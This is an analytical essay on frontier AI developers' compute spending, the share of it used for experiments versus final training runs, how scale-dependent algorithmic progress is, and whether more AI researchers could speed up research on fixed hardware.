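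The guess about amortisation matters much less. With no adjustment for it, development compute costs $4 billion, and final training runs make up 12% of that. With amortisation over four years, the total is $7 billion, and final runs make up 7%.

Most of the $500 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives

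63,000 chips × 2,930 hours × $2.12 per hour ≈ $390 million

Using the low end of every range gives $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion. GPT-4.5 could therefore account for 3% to 24% of development spending, which leaves more than three-quarters for other work even at the high end.

That other work includes generating synthetic data as well as running experiments, so nine-tenths is an upper limit on the share for experiments. No company has published a full breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, 6% of its research and development compute went on safety work and 12% on research driven by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

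### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu looked for other companies to compare it with. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research and development compute. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of the final training runs.

Denain and Wu took a year of each company's spending and matched it with the models released in a year that started one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

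cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed (its utilisation) and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with the same top speed but slower memory and connections. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million, and the full ranges put the cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but the article gives two different utilisation ranges for it, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

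To combine these uncertainties, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each run used the same utilisation and price for every model, so an error in either shifts a company's whole total instead of averaging out across models.

Dividing 1 by the share for final runs gives a multiplier, which is the number of dollars of development compute for each dollar spent on final runs:

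| Company | Development compute | Share for final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, leaving out its Hailuo models | $141 million | 12.2% (6.4–23.5%) | 8.2 (4.3–15.6) |

The last row leaves out the Hailuo models because MiniMax's result depends heavily on one of them, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, or between 4% and 36% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on development compute. Leaving out the Hailuo models brings MiniMax close to the other two companies, but it makes the final runs' share too low, because the $141 million still includes experiments for Hailuo.

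This estimate of Z.ai's share may be too high. The $216 million covers compute rented from other companies but not research run on Z.ai's own hardware, although Z.ai seems to own little.

### Using the multiplier

If a company says that training a model cost $100 million, these multipliers suggest that it spent about $400 million to $1 billion on development compute for each model of that size. This estimate is an average over a year of work and can be badly wrong for a particular model, because one experiment may help several models or none.

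The multiplier is smaller in FLOP, because chips sit idle more during experiments. If a dollar of experiments buys r times as many FLOP as a dollar of final training, a multiplier of m in dollars becomes

1 + r × (m − 1)

in FLOP. With r at one half, OpenAI's multiplier falls from 10.4 to 5.7, Z.ai's from 8.1 to 4.6 and MiniMax's from 4.4 to 2.7. Nobody has published a figure for r, so one half is only an illustration. Even so, experiments and other preparation would still take more FLOP than the final runs at all three companies.

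The multiplier also raises the number of copies that a company can run. By the 6ND rule, the chips that train a model on 10¹³ tokens in 90 days can run about 390,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second. Suppose that this run accounts for a tenth of a year's development spending. The company then has, on average,

10 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

times as many chips for development as it used in the run. All of them together could run about 960,000 copies, with the same corrections for memory and reasoning as before. But the company would have to stop its experiments to do this, and the copies would then have no way to test their ideas.

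### Small training runs and large research budgets

Anthropic's total development compute now seems to be far larger than the compute used for its final training runs. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). He added that people often overestimate the figure. Yet Anthropic told investors that developing and running its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

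The limit of 10²⁶ includes post-training, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the limit covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have taken more compute.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with Anthropic's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1.7 million. If the chips reach 40% of top speed, then

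10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (1.19 × 10⁶ chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 210,000 seconds

or about two and a half days. Training ten such models would take the whole fleet 24 days, which is less than 7% of a year. A larger model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would add another 12 days. Anthropic has also rented much more hardware since then, so the true share for final runs may be lower still.

A company may use little compute in each final training run and still want as much compute as it can get, because more compute lets it test more ideas or test them at a larger scale. Anthropic's statement to investors covers serving customers as well as research, so it doesn't show how much faster research would go with more compute, or whether more or better researchers could get the same results from fewer experiments.

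OpenAI's figures also support this, since GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's while the company's development budget grew. The 2024 multiplier of ten may therefore be too low for later years. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again once companies had learned to use more compute in post-training, which would lower the multiplier.

### Does serving users now take more compute than development?

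Serving users has grown to about half of OpenAI's compute, but Anthropic still spends more on development. The estimates for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025 come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending:

| Company and period | Share of compute spending that went on serving users |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | less than a third |
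| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% |

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so development and serving users each took roughly $8 billion. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, which at Epoch AI's high estimate equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Counting those chips would raise the share of compute used to serve users to about 60%, but OpenAI couldn't simply switch them to research.

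The compute used for development can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If the company divided its compute in the same way as its spending, the amount it used for development roughly tripled, from the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s to 870,000.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to the document it filed in October before a planned sale of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). If all the rest went on development,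 Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic pays for the compute that its cloud partners use to run its models, so the share for serving customers includes that compute.

The share fell even though revenue in those six months was 14 times as high as a year earlier. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving users for each dollar of revenue in 2025, and less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure comes from press reports, so part of the drop may be a difference in accounting, but customers also seem to be paying much more for each unit of compute.

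The balance may shift again. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's quarterly bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure includes $5 billion of short-term commitments, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), and short-term compute costs far more than compute bought on multi-year contracts. Anthropic's FLOP therefore probably grew by less than its bill.

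### What an imitator can save

Denain and Wu list several ways a company behind the leader can learn which ideas worked and skip the failed experiments. Researchers publish papers, rumours spread, and competitors can study how a leading model behaves or train their own models on its answers.

An imitator who needed no experiments could have repeated OpenAI's final runs of 2024 for about $480 million instead of $5 billion, a saving of about nine-tenths. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies behind the frontier, saved much less. At MiniMax's ratio of development compute to final-run compute, the same final runs would correspond to $2.1 billion of development compute, and at Z.ai's, $3.9 billion. By this measure, following the leader saves between a fifth and three-fifths of the cost.

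An imitator also gains by waiting, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The lowest estimate cited in *The Closing Window* is a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a company that started a year later would need $160 million for the final runs and about $700 million to $1.3 billion for all development.

McCandlish's figure suggests that many companies could afford a final run. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million, compared with the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic spent on development compute in six months. The low cost of final runs worries backslashN, because some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and a developer who knew the right algorithms might not need one. But that developer would also need the training data and the details of the method, and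 would probably have to run some experiments to get everything working.

If imitators skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their development compute than of the leader's. MiniMax fits, and Anthropic has also accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

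Three companies are too few to show whether distance from the frontier affects the share of development compute used for experiments, especially when leaving out one family of models removes most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI. The companies also differ in other ways. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on development as either of the others, and MiniMax earned about a third of its revenue from video.

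The one-quarter delay between spending and release is also a guess. OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025. If spending had been growing at that rate and the delay was actually two quarters, the spending that produced the same models was about a fifth lower, and final training runs took 12% of it instead of 9.6%.

Even exact figures for a hundred companies would show only what share of their development compute they chose to use for experiments. A company behind the frontier may run many experiments because copying is hard, or because it hopes to overtake the leader with its own ideas. To measure how much compute it takes to catch up, we would need to know how much a company used to reach a level that another had already reached, and how much of the method it knew when it started.

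## Do better algorithms have to be discovered at large scale?

Companies could spend far less on experiments if small ones reliably showed what works in a large model. Researchers needed little compute to find many of the ideas behind today's models. But the largest gains from those ideas appear only in large training runs, and at least one important discovery required large experiments.

### How a gain can depend on scale

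The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new algorithm is how many times less training compute it needs than an old one to reach the same performance. An invented algorithm might compare with its predecessor like this:

10¹⁸ FLOP with the old algorithm = 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the new one, a gain of 2

10²⁴ FLOP with the old algorithm = 10²² FLOP with the new one, a gain of 100

Such an algorithm is *scale-dependent*. A researcher who tests it only on small models will see a gain of 2 and may not pursue it. If an algorithm's gain is the same at every scale, one small test is enough to measure it.

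The reason a gain can grow lies in how a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls with training compute C. The curve is roughly

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The values of a and α depend on the algorithm. If two algorithms have the same α, the better one has a constant gain. If the new one has a larger α, its gain grows in proportion to

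C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new algorithm. When α is a third larger, a hundred times as much compute makes the gain about 4.6 times as large.

### Which algorithms produced the progress?

Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

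The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a model at a time and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. On a small Transformer, replacing a modern version of the optimizer Adam with an older method, SGD, raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers made a 1.87-fold difference, and different learning rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

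The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from the later refinements to the Transformer multiply to a factor of about 3.5, but using all the refinements together gave a factor of only 1.3. Small improvements like these couldn't combine to give anything near 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an earlier design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer, which lacks four of the later refinements. As scale increased, its loss fell at nearly the same rate as the modern Transformer's, so those refinements seem to give about the same gain at any scale.

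The LSTM's loss fell more slowly than the Transformer's as compute increased. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. By the formula above, the Transformer's α is about a third larger than the LSTM's.

Another scale-dependent change was in how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With a hundred times as much compute, their rule gives 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly tenfold each. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after one of their models.

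The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching, which gives about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (typical of leading models in 2023), and 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Extending these trends to larger models gave the paper's main result, which a later revision made considerably smaller:

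| | Original version, 2017 to 2025 | Revised version, up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain over the LSTM | 21,400 | 3,360 |
| From LSTM to Transformer | 846 | 352 |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | nearly 10 | 3.7 |
| Share of progress from these two changes | 91% | 88% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. The columns differ partly because one covers two more years, but the revision also halved the estimate for 2023, which was originally 6,930. Both versions attribute nearly all of the progress to the same two changes.

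### Progress with compute held constant

If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have grown by a factor of only 155 from 2017 to 2025, instead of 21,400, according to Forethought. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

Progress of 155-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP fits the experiments better than the 20-fold figure in one passage of the original version of *On the Origin*. Extending the trend from 10¹⁷ FLOP gives a gain of about 60-fold from the Transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, add another factor of 2. Together, these gains come to about 120-fold.

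Most of the factor of 155 therefore comes from the switch to the Transformer at the start of the period. Later improvements together contribute a factor of less than three over eight years.

A single old improvement can look like a series of new ones if its benefit grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer who switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards changes only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's gain is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual method of measurement counts this as another tenfold algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large modern models improves by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but does not improve when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

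These numbers rest on a very long extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at the 40 tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used. The leading models of 2023 took some 65,000 times as much. A slightly different slope at small scale would greatly change the gain at large scale. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

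Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the paper claims. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ a lot, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

Better data, which the experiments left out, may have brought much larger gains at a fixed scale. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat can train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at the factors behind this 600-fold fall: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code better suited to the chips, and 8 from better data. If the guess is about right, improvements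 other than cheaper hardware cut the cost a hundredfold in seven years, halving it roughly every 13 months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports far faster progress. In its data, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. Its forecast for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. These figures describe imitators catching up with a capability that another model already has, so they are a poor guide to how fast a frontier AI could improve on a fixed amount of compute.

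### The XLab study and its critics

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) studied the same question through past papers and a few small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) sorts algorithms into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or even hurt until the developer uses more compute.

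Sanderson and colleagues classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50 times, based on the translation tests in the original Transformer paper. On English-to-French, the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, 23 times as much as the smaller Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The larger Transformer did about as well as a group of older models that had taken 52 times as much compute. They also classed mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, with a gain of about 7 times.

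The experiments compared small language models of two sizes, trained with and without particular algorithms. Three compute-independent algorithms together gave a gain of up to 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs when it runs, made the smaller models worse, while the larger models performed about as well with it as without it.

Josephson (2025), who led this work, concluded from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99% of the historical gains came from compute-dependent advances, and argued that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. On this view, a software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than it seems, because AI researchers couldn't find the most valuable algorithms without more hardware.

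A commenter on Josephson's post replied that the important question is whether small experiments can find improvements that work at large scale, even if they don't work equally well at both scales. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all came from papers whose final experiments used around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few hours. The commenter suspected that the researchers had first noticed the benefits using 5 to 100 times less compute.

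This objection is right about discovery. The Transformer beat its rivals by a factor of 20 or more in its first published tests, so nobody needed a frontier training run to notice its advantage. Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in smaller experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Josephson's version. But large single advances are the easiest to spot, as the commenter admitted, so these three may not be typical.

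The commenter also objected that the experiments don't test the main claim. The researchers tested only one compute-dependent algorithm, multi-query attention, and they measured its effect on loss, although its purpose is to make models cheaper to run. The XLab study's case for compute-dependence therefore rests almost entirely on the researchers' reading of older papers. *On the Origin* is much better evidence because it measures the gain at several scales.

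Davidson had already argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though developers can run fewer experiments close to the size of their largest models. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is plausible, but Josephson still concedes that experiments well below frontier scale are usually enough.

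### How much compute did past discoveries take?

About half of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied took no more compute than training GPT-2. A hardware limit equivalent to eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett counts an innovation as allowed only if the original experiments stayed under the limit. This overstates the effect of a hardware limit, because researchers could have run their experiments for longer on less hardware.

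Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount of calculation. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic or to divide it among chips, and researchers can test them without training a whole model. Some still required many chips. For example, developing PTD-P, a method for splitting a training run across a large cluster, took hardware equal to about 480 H100s. An AI running on a handful of chips couldn't test such a method at full size, but it would also have little use for one.

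The Transformer is among the half of innovations that could have been discovered under a limit of eight H100s. Its inventors trained each model on a machine with eight P100 GPUs, which together have less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Chinchilla scaling could not have been discovered under a limit at GPT-2's level, because the experiments behind it took about 10²³ FLOP, or 2,600 times as much as the Transformer's. Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, so half of the innovations could account for more or less than half of the total gain.

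The amount of hardware used in the original experiments has also grown, by a factor of 2.14 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need significant compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s is a small part of a leading company's hardware, but far more than a personal computer.

### Finding an algorithm and using it

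The compute needed to find an algorithm can differ enormously from the compute needed to get its full benefit:

| | Transformer | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the original experiments | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Gain at a small scale | 6 to 8 at 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 | 3.7 |

Finding the Transformer took little compute, because its advantage was already large in models that an H100 could train in seconds. Developers had to train models with about ten million times as much compute to increase that advantage from a factor of 6 to a factor of 352.

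Chinchilla scaling took large experiments to find because the mistake it corrects does little harm in small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers overlooked the mistake for two years partly for this reason and partly because exposing it required many big training runs. But by the time the correction mattered, leading developers had the compute to discover it.

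A researcher with little compute can look for a better slope instead of a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's larger α in models of 29 million parameters or fewer, using eight V100s, an older type of GPU. An H100 could train the largest of their Transformers in about seven minutes. But an AI looking for something new wouldn't know which unfamiliar design deserved careful tuning at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, which most researchers would discard.

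It is still unclear how far researchers can trust a slope. One commenter on Josephson's post pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Another asked whether OpenAI had foreseen how GPT-4.5 would turn out, since it presumably ran small experiments for that model too. A model's loss may match the prediction even if the model is less useful than expected.

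Methods that do well in small tests can also fail at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out low-quality training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A developer who chose methods only by their results on small models would therefore filter the data even with enough compute to do better without filtering.

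Even with a perfect method for finding better algorithms, researchers would still need compute to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple models of how algorithms and training compute determine capability. In the standard model, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so algorithms a thousand times better make AI a thousand times more capable. In an extreme scale-dependent model, better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute. In that case, automated researchers might quickly discover many excellent algorithms but have to wait for more hardware before benefiting from them.

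The real relationship is somewhere between these two. The Transformer was useful at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested, and nanochat's better data and code made a model of GPT-2's ability far cheaper to train.

### Why do algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates?

In 2013, Hanson asked why algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. The similarity is odd because huge companies with large research budgets make hardware, while many small groups of specialists develop algorithms and copy each other's work.

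Hanson relied partly on research by Katja Grace, who examined several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Grace found gains from algorithms to be roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace called the estimates optimistic, since people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast and easy to measure.

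Hanson considered several explanations. Both fields are digital, so formal reasoning may help them equally, but many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Engineers in both fields also use software tools, and better tools might speed up both, though accounts of the two fields don't describe tools as that important. Better algorithms might drive progress in hardware, but Hanson knew of little evidence that they do.

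Hanson found it most plausible that hardware drives progress in algorithms. Faster machines let researchers test more ideas, and some of those ideas are better than any known before. He later added that people might already know better algorithms that are too demanding for small machines, and adopt them as hardware improves.

Better hardware can help researchers find new algorithms, and it can make existing algorithms more useful. Chinchilla scaling is an example of the first, since it came out of experiments that few researchers could have run a decade earlier. The Transformer is an example of the second, since it took little compute to find and its advantage grew with every increase in scale. In both cases, algorithmic progress slows when hardware stops improving, and Hanson concluded that self-improving software was less likely to make huge gains by itself.

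We can't tell from the historical record how much of the progress depends on hardware, because almost everything else grew at the same time. Compute budgets for notable models rose about fourfold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, while the number of researchers and published ideas increased. Nobody has observed a period in which thousands of capable researchers worked on language models with a fixed amount of compute.

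### Could progress continue on fixed hardware?

Scale dependence could slow progress once hardware stops growing. If Forethought's figures are right, about half of the past rate of improvement came from moving to larger training runs. Most of the improvement that remained at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the Transformer, so progress on fixed hardware would be slower still without another discovery of that size. A commenter on Josephson's post similarly argued that if developers have kept up the pace by moving to larger scales, further improvements should be much harder to find when compute is held constant.

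But Forethought points out that scale dependence also makes the past a less reliable guide. If each new level of compute opens up a pool of algorithms that were previously useless or undiscoverable, a software intelligence explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP might find many algorithms that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. The pools at larger scales might also be richer. Forethought compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do many things that no other primate can.

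More compute may also make good algorithms easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. An algorithm that gives a threefold gain now might give a hundredfold gain later, so discovering it late could cause a sudden jump.

Measurements support the argument for slower progress, while the argument for faster progress depends on pools that nobody has seen. Even with fixed hardware, though, a lab can do a larger training run by letting it run for longer. The chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days, so they could finish one of 10²⁸ FLOP in eight months. If an algorithm's gain grew with scale as the Transformer's did, it would be more than four times as large in the longer run. An eight-month run wouldn't help in a takeoff lasting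 days, but it might matter in one lasting a year or two.

Almost all of these measurements concern pre-training, but the largest recent gains came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before rewarding success can teach it anything, and several studies found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. No study has measured the gain from reinforcement learning across a range of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

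Such a study would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, so a researcher has to decide what to hold constant in each. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may be that it improves models at tasks unlike those they trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Barnett and the XLab researchers both left post-training out of their work. Dean expected post-training to take 95% of the compute in training runs by late 2027, so the best evidence on scale dependence covers a shrinking part of what AI companies do.

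## Can more AI researchers make up for a fixed supply of compute?

A company that runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers still has to test their ideas, and the tests need chips too. If good research takes a lot of experiment compute, most of the extra researchers will be waiting for results. If they can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, progress could keep accelerating on the hardware the company already has.

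### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists describe this trade-off with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. The usual choice for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AIs do it. All three are relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

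σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. At σ = 1, where ρ = 0, the formula takes a simpler form called Cobb–Douglas:

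Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Now keep compute at K = 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = γ^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (γ = 0.5), this ceiling is about 6 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4 (2^2.5) and 32 times at ρ = −0.2 (2^5).

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
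| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Apart from the first row, the value of ρ makes little difference with ten times the labour and an enormous difference with 100,000 times.

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If companies buy their inputs efficiently, γ equals the share of research spending that goes on compute today. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that share at about two-thirds. With γ at two-thirds, the ceilings fall to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, so assuming equal weights is generous about how much adding researchers can help.

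### Would the ceiling stop a software intelligence explosion?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a fixed supply of compute would probably hold back progress even if there were more AI researchers. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI says that with this value, a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

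The article doesn't show the calculation, but we can reconstruct one. Let r be the *returns to research*, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in step with efficiency. Progress then accelerates only while

r × (percentage gain in Y from 1% more labour) > 1

With equal weights, 1% more labour raises Y by 0.5% at first, and the gain shrinks as labour becomes more plentiful. If r is 2 or less, acceleration never starts. If ρ is −0.4, acceleration stops once labour has grown 5.7-fold when r is 3, and before labour has grown tenfold for any r below about 3.5.

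Most estimates of r are well below 3. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each rests on a single data point. Under Cobb–Douglas, 1% more labour always raises Y by (1 − γ)%. If compute's share, γ, is two-thirds, the effective returns are a third of r, and Ho and Whitfill say this puts all their estimates below 1.

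These estimates may even be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed more hardware.

Epoch AI also notes that, of the software fields it studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. Better programming tools have already automated much of the work of research without any dramatic acceleration. But Epoch AI acknowledges that all this evidence is poor and that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and a figure from factories is a weak guide to it.

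### Davidson's replies

Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was defending an earlier report he co-wrote, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which assumed ρ = 0 and so had no ceiling.

One reply is that AI researchers could also become more able and think faster, while factory studies measure only what happens when a company hires more people of the usual kind. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

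That is slightly above 5.7, the ceiling for any number of ordinary researchers at ρ = −0.4. If the guess is right, greater ability must help in some way that adding researchers doesn't. Better researchers probably choose better experiments, and an AI that needs half as many experiments to reach the same conclusion has in effect doubled K. The reasoning is sound, but we can't determine the size of the effect from eight people's guesses.

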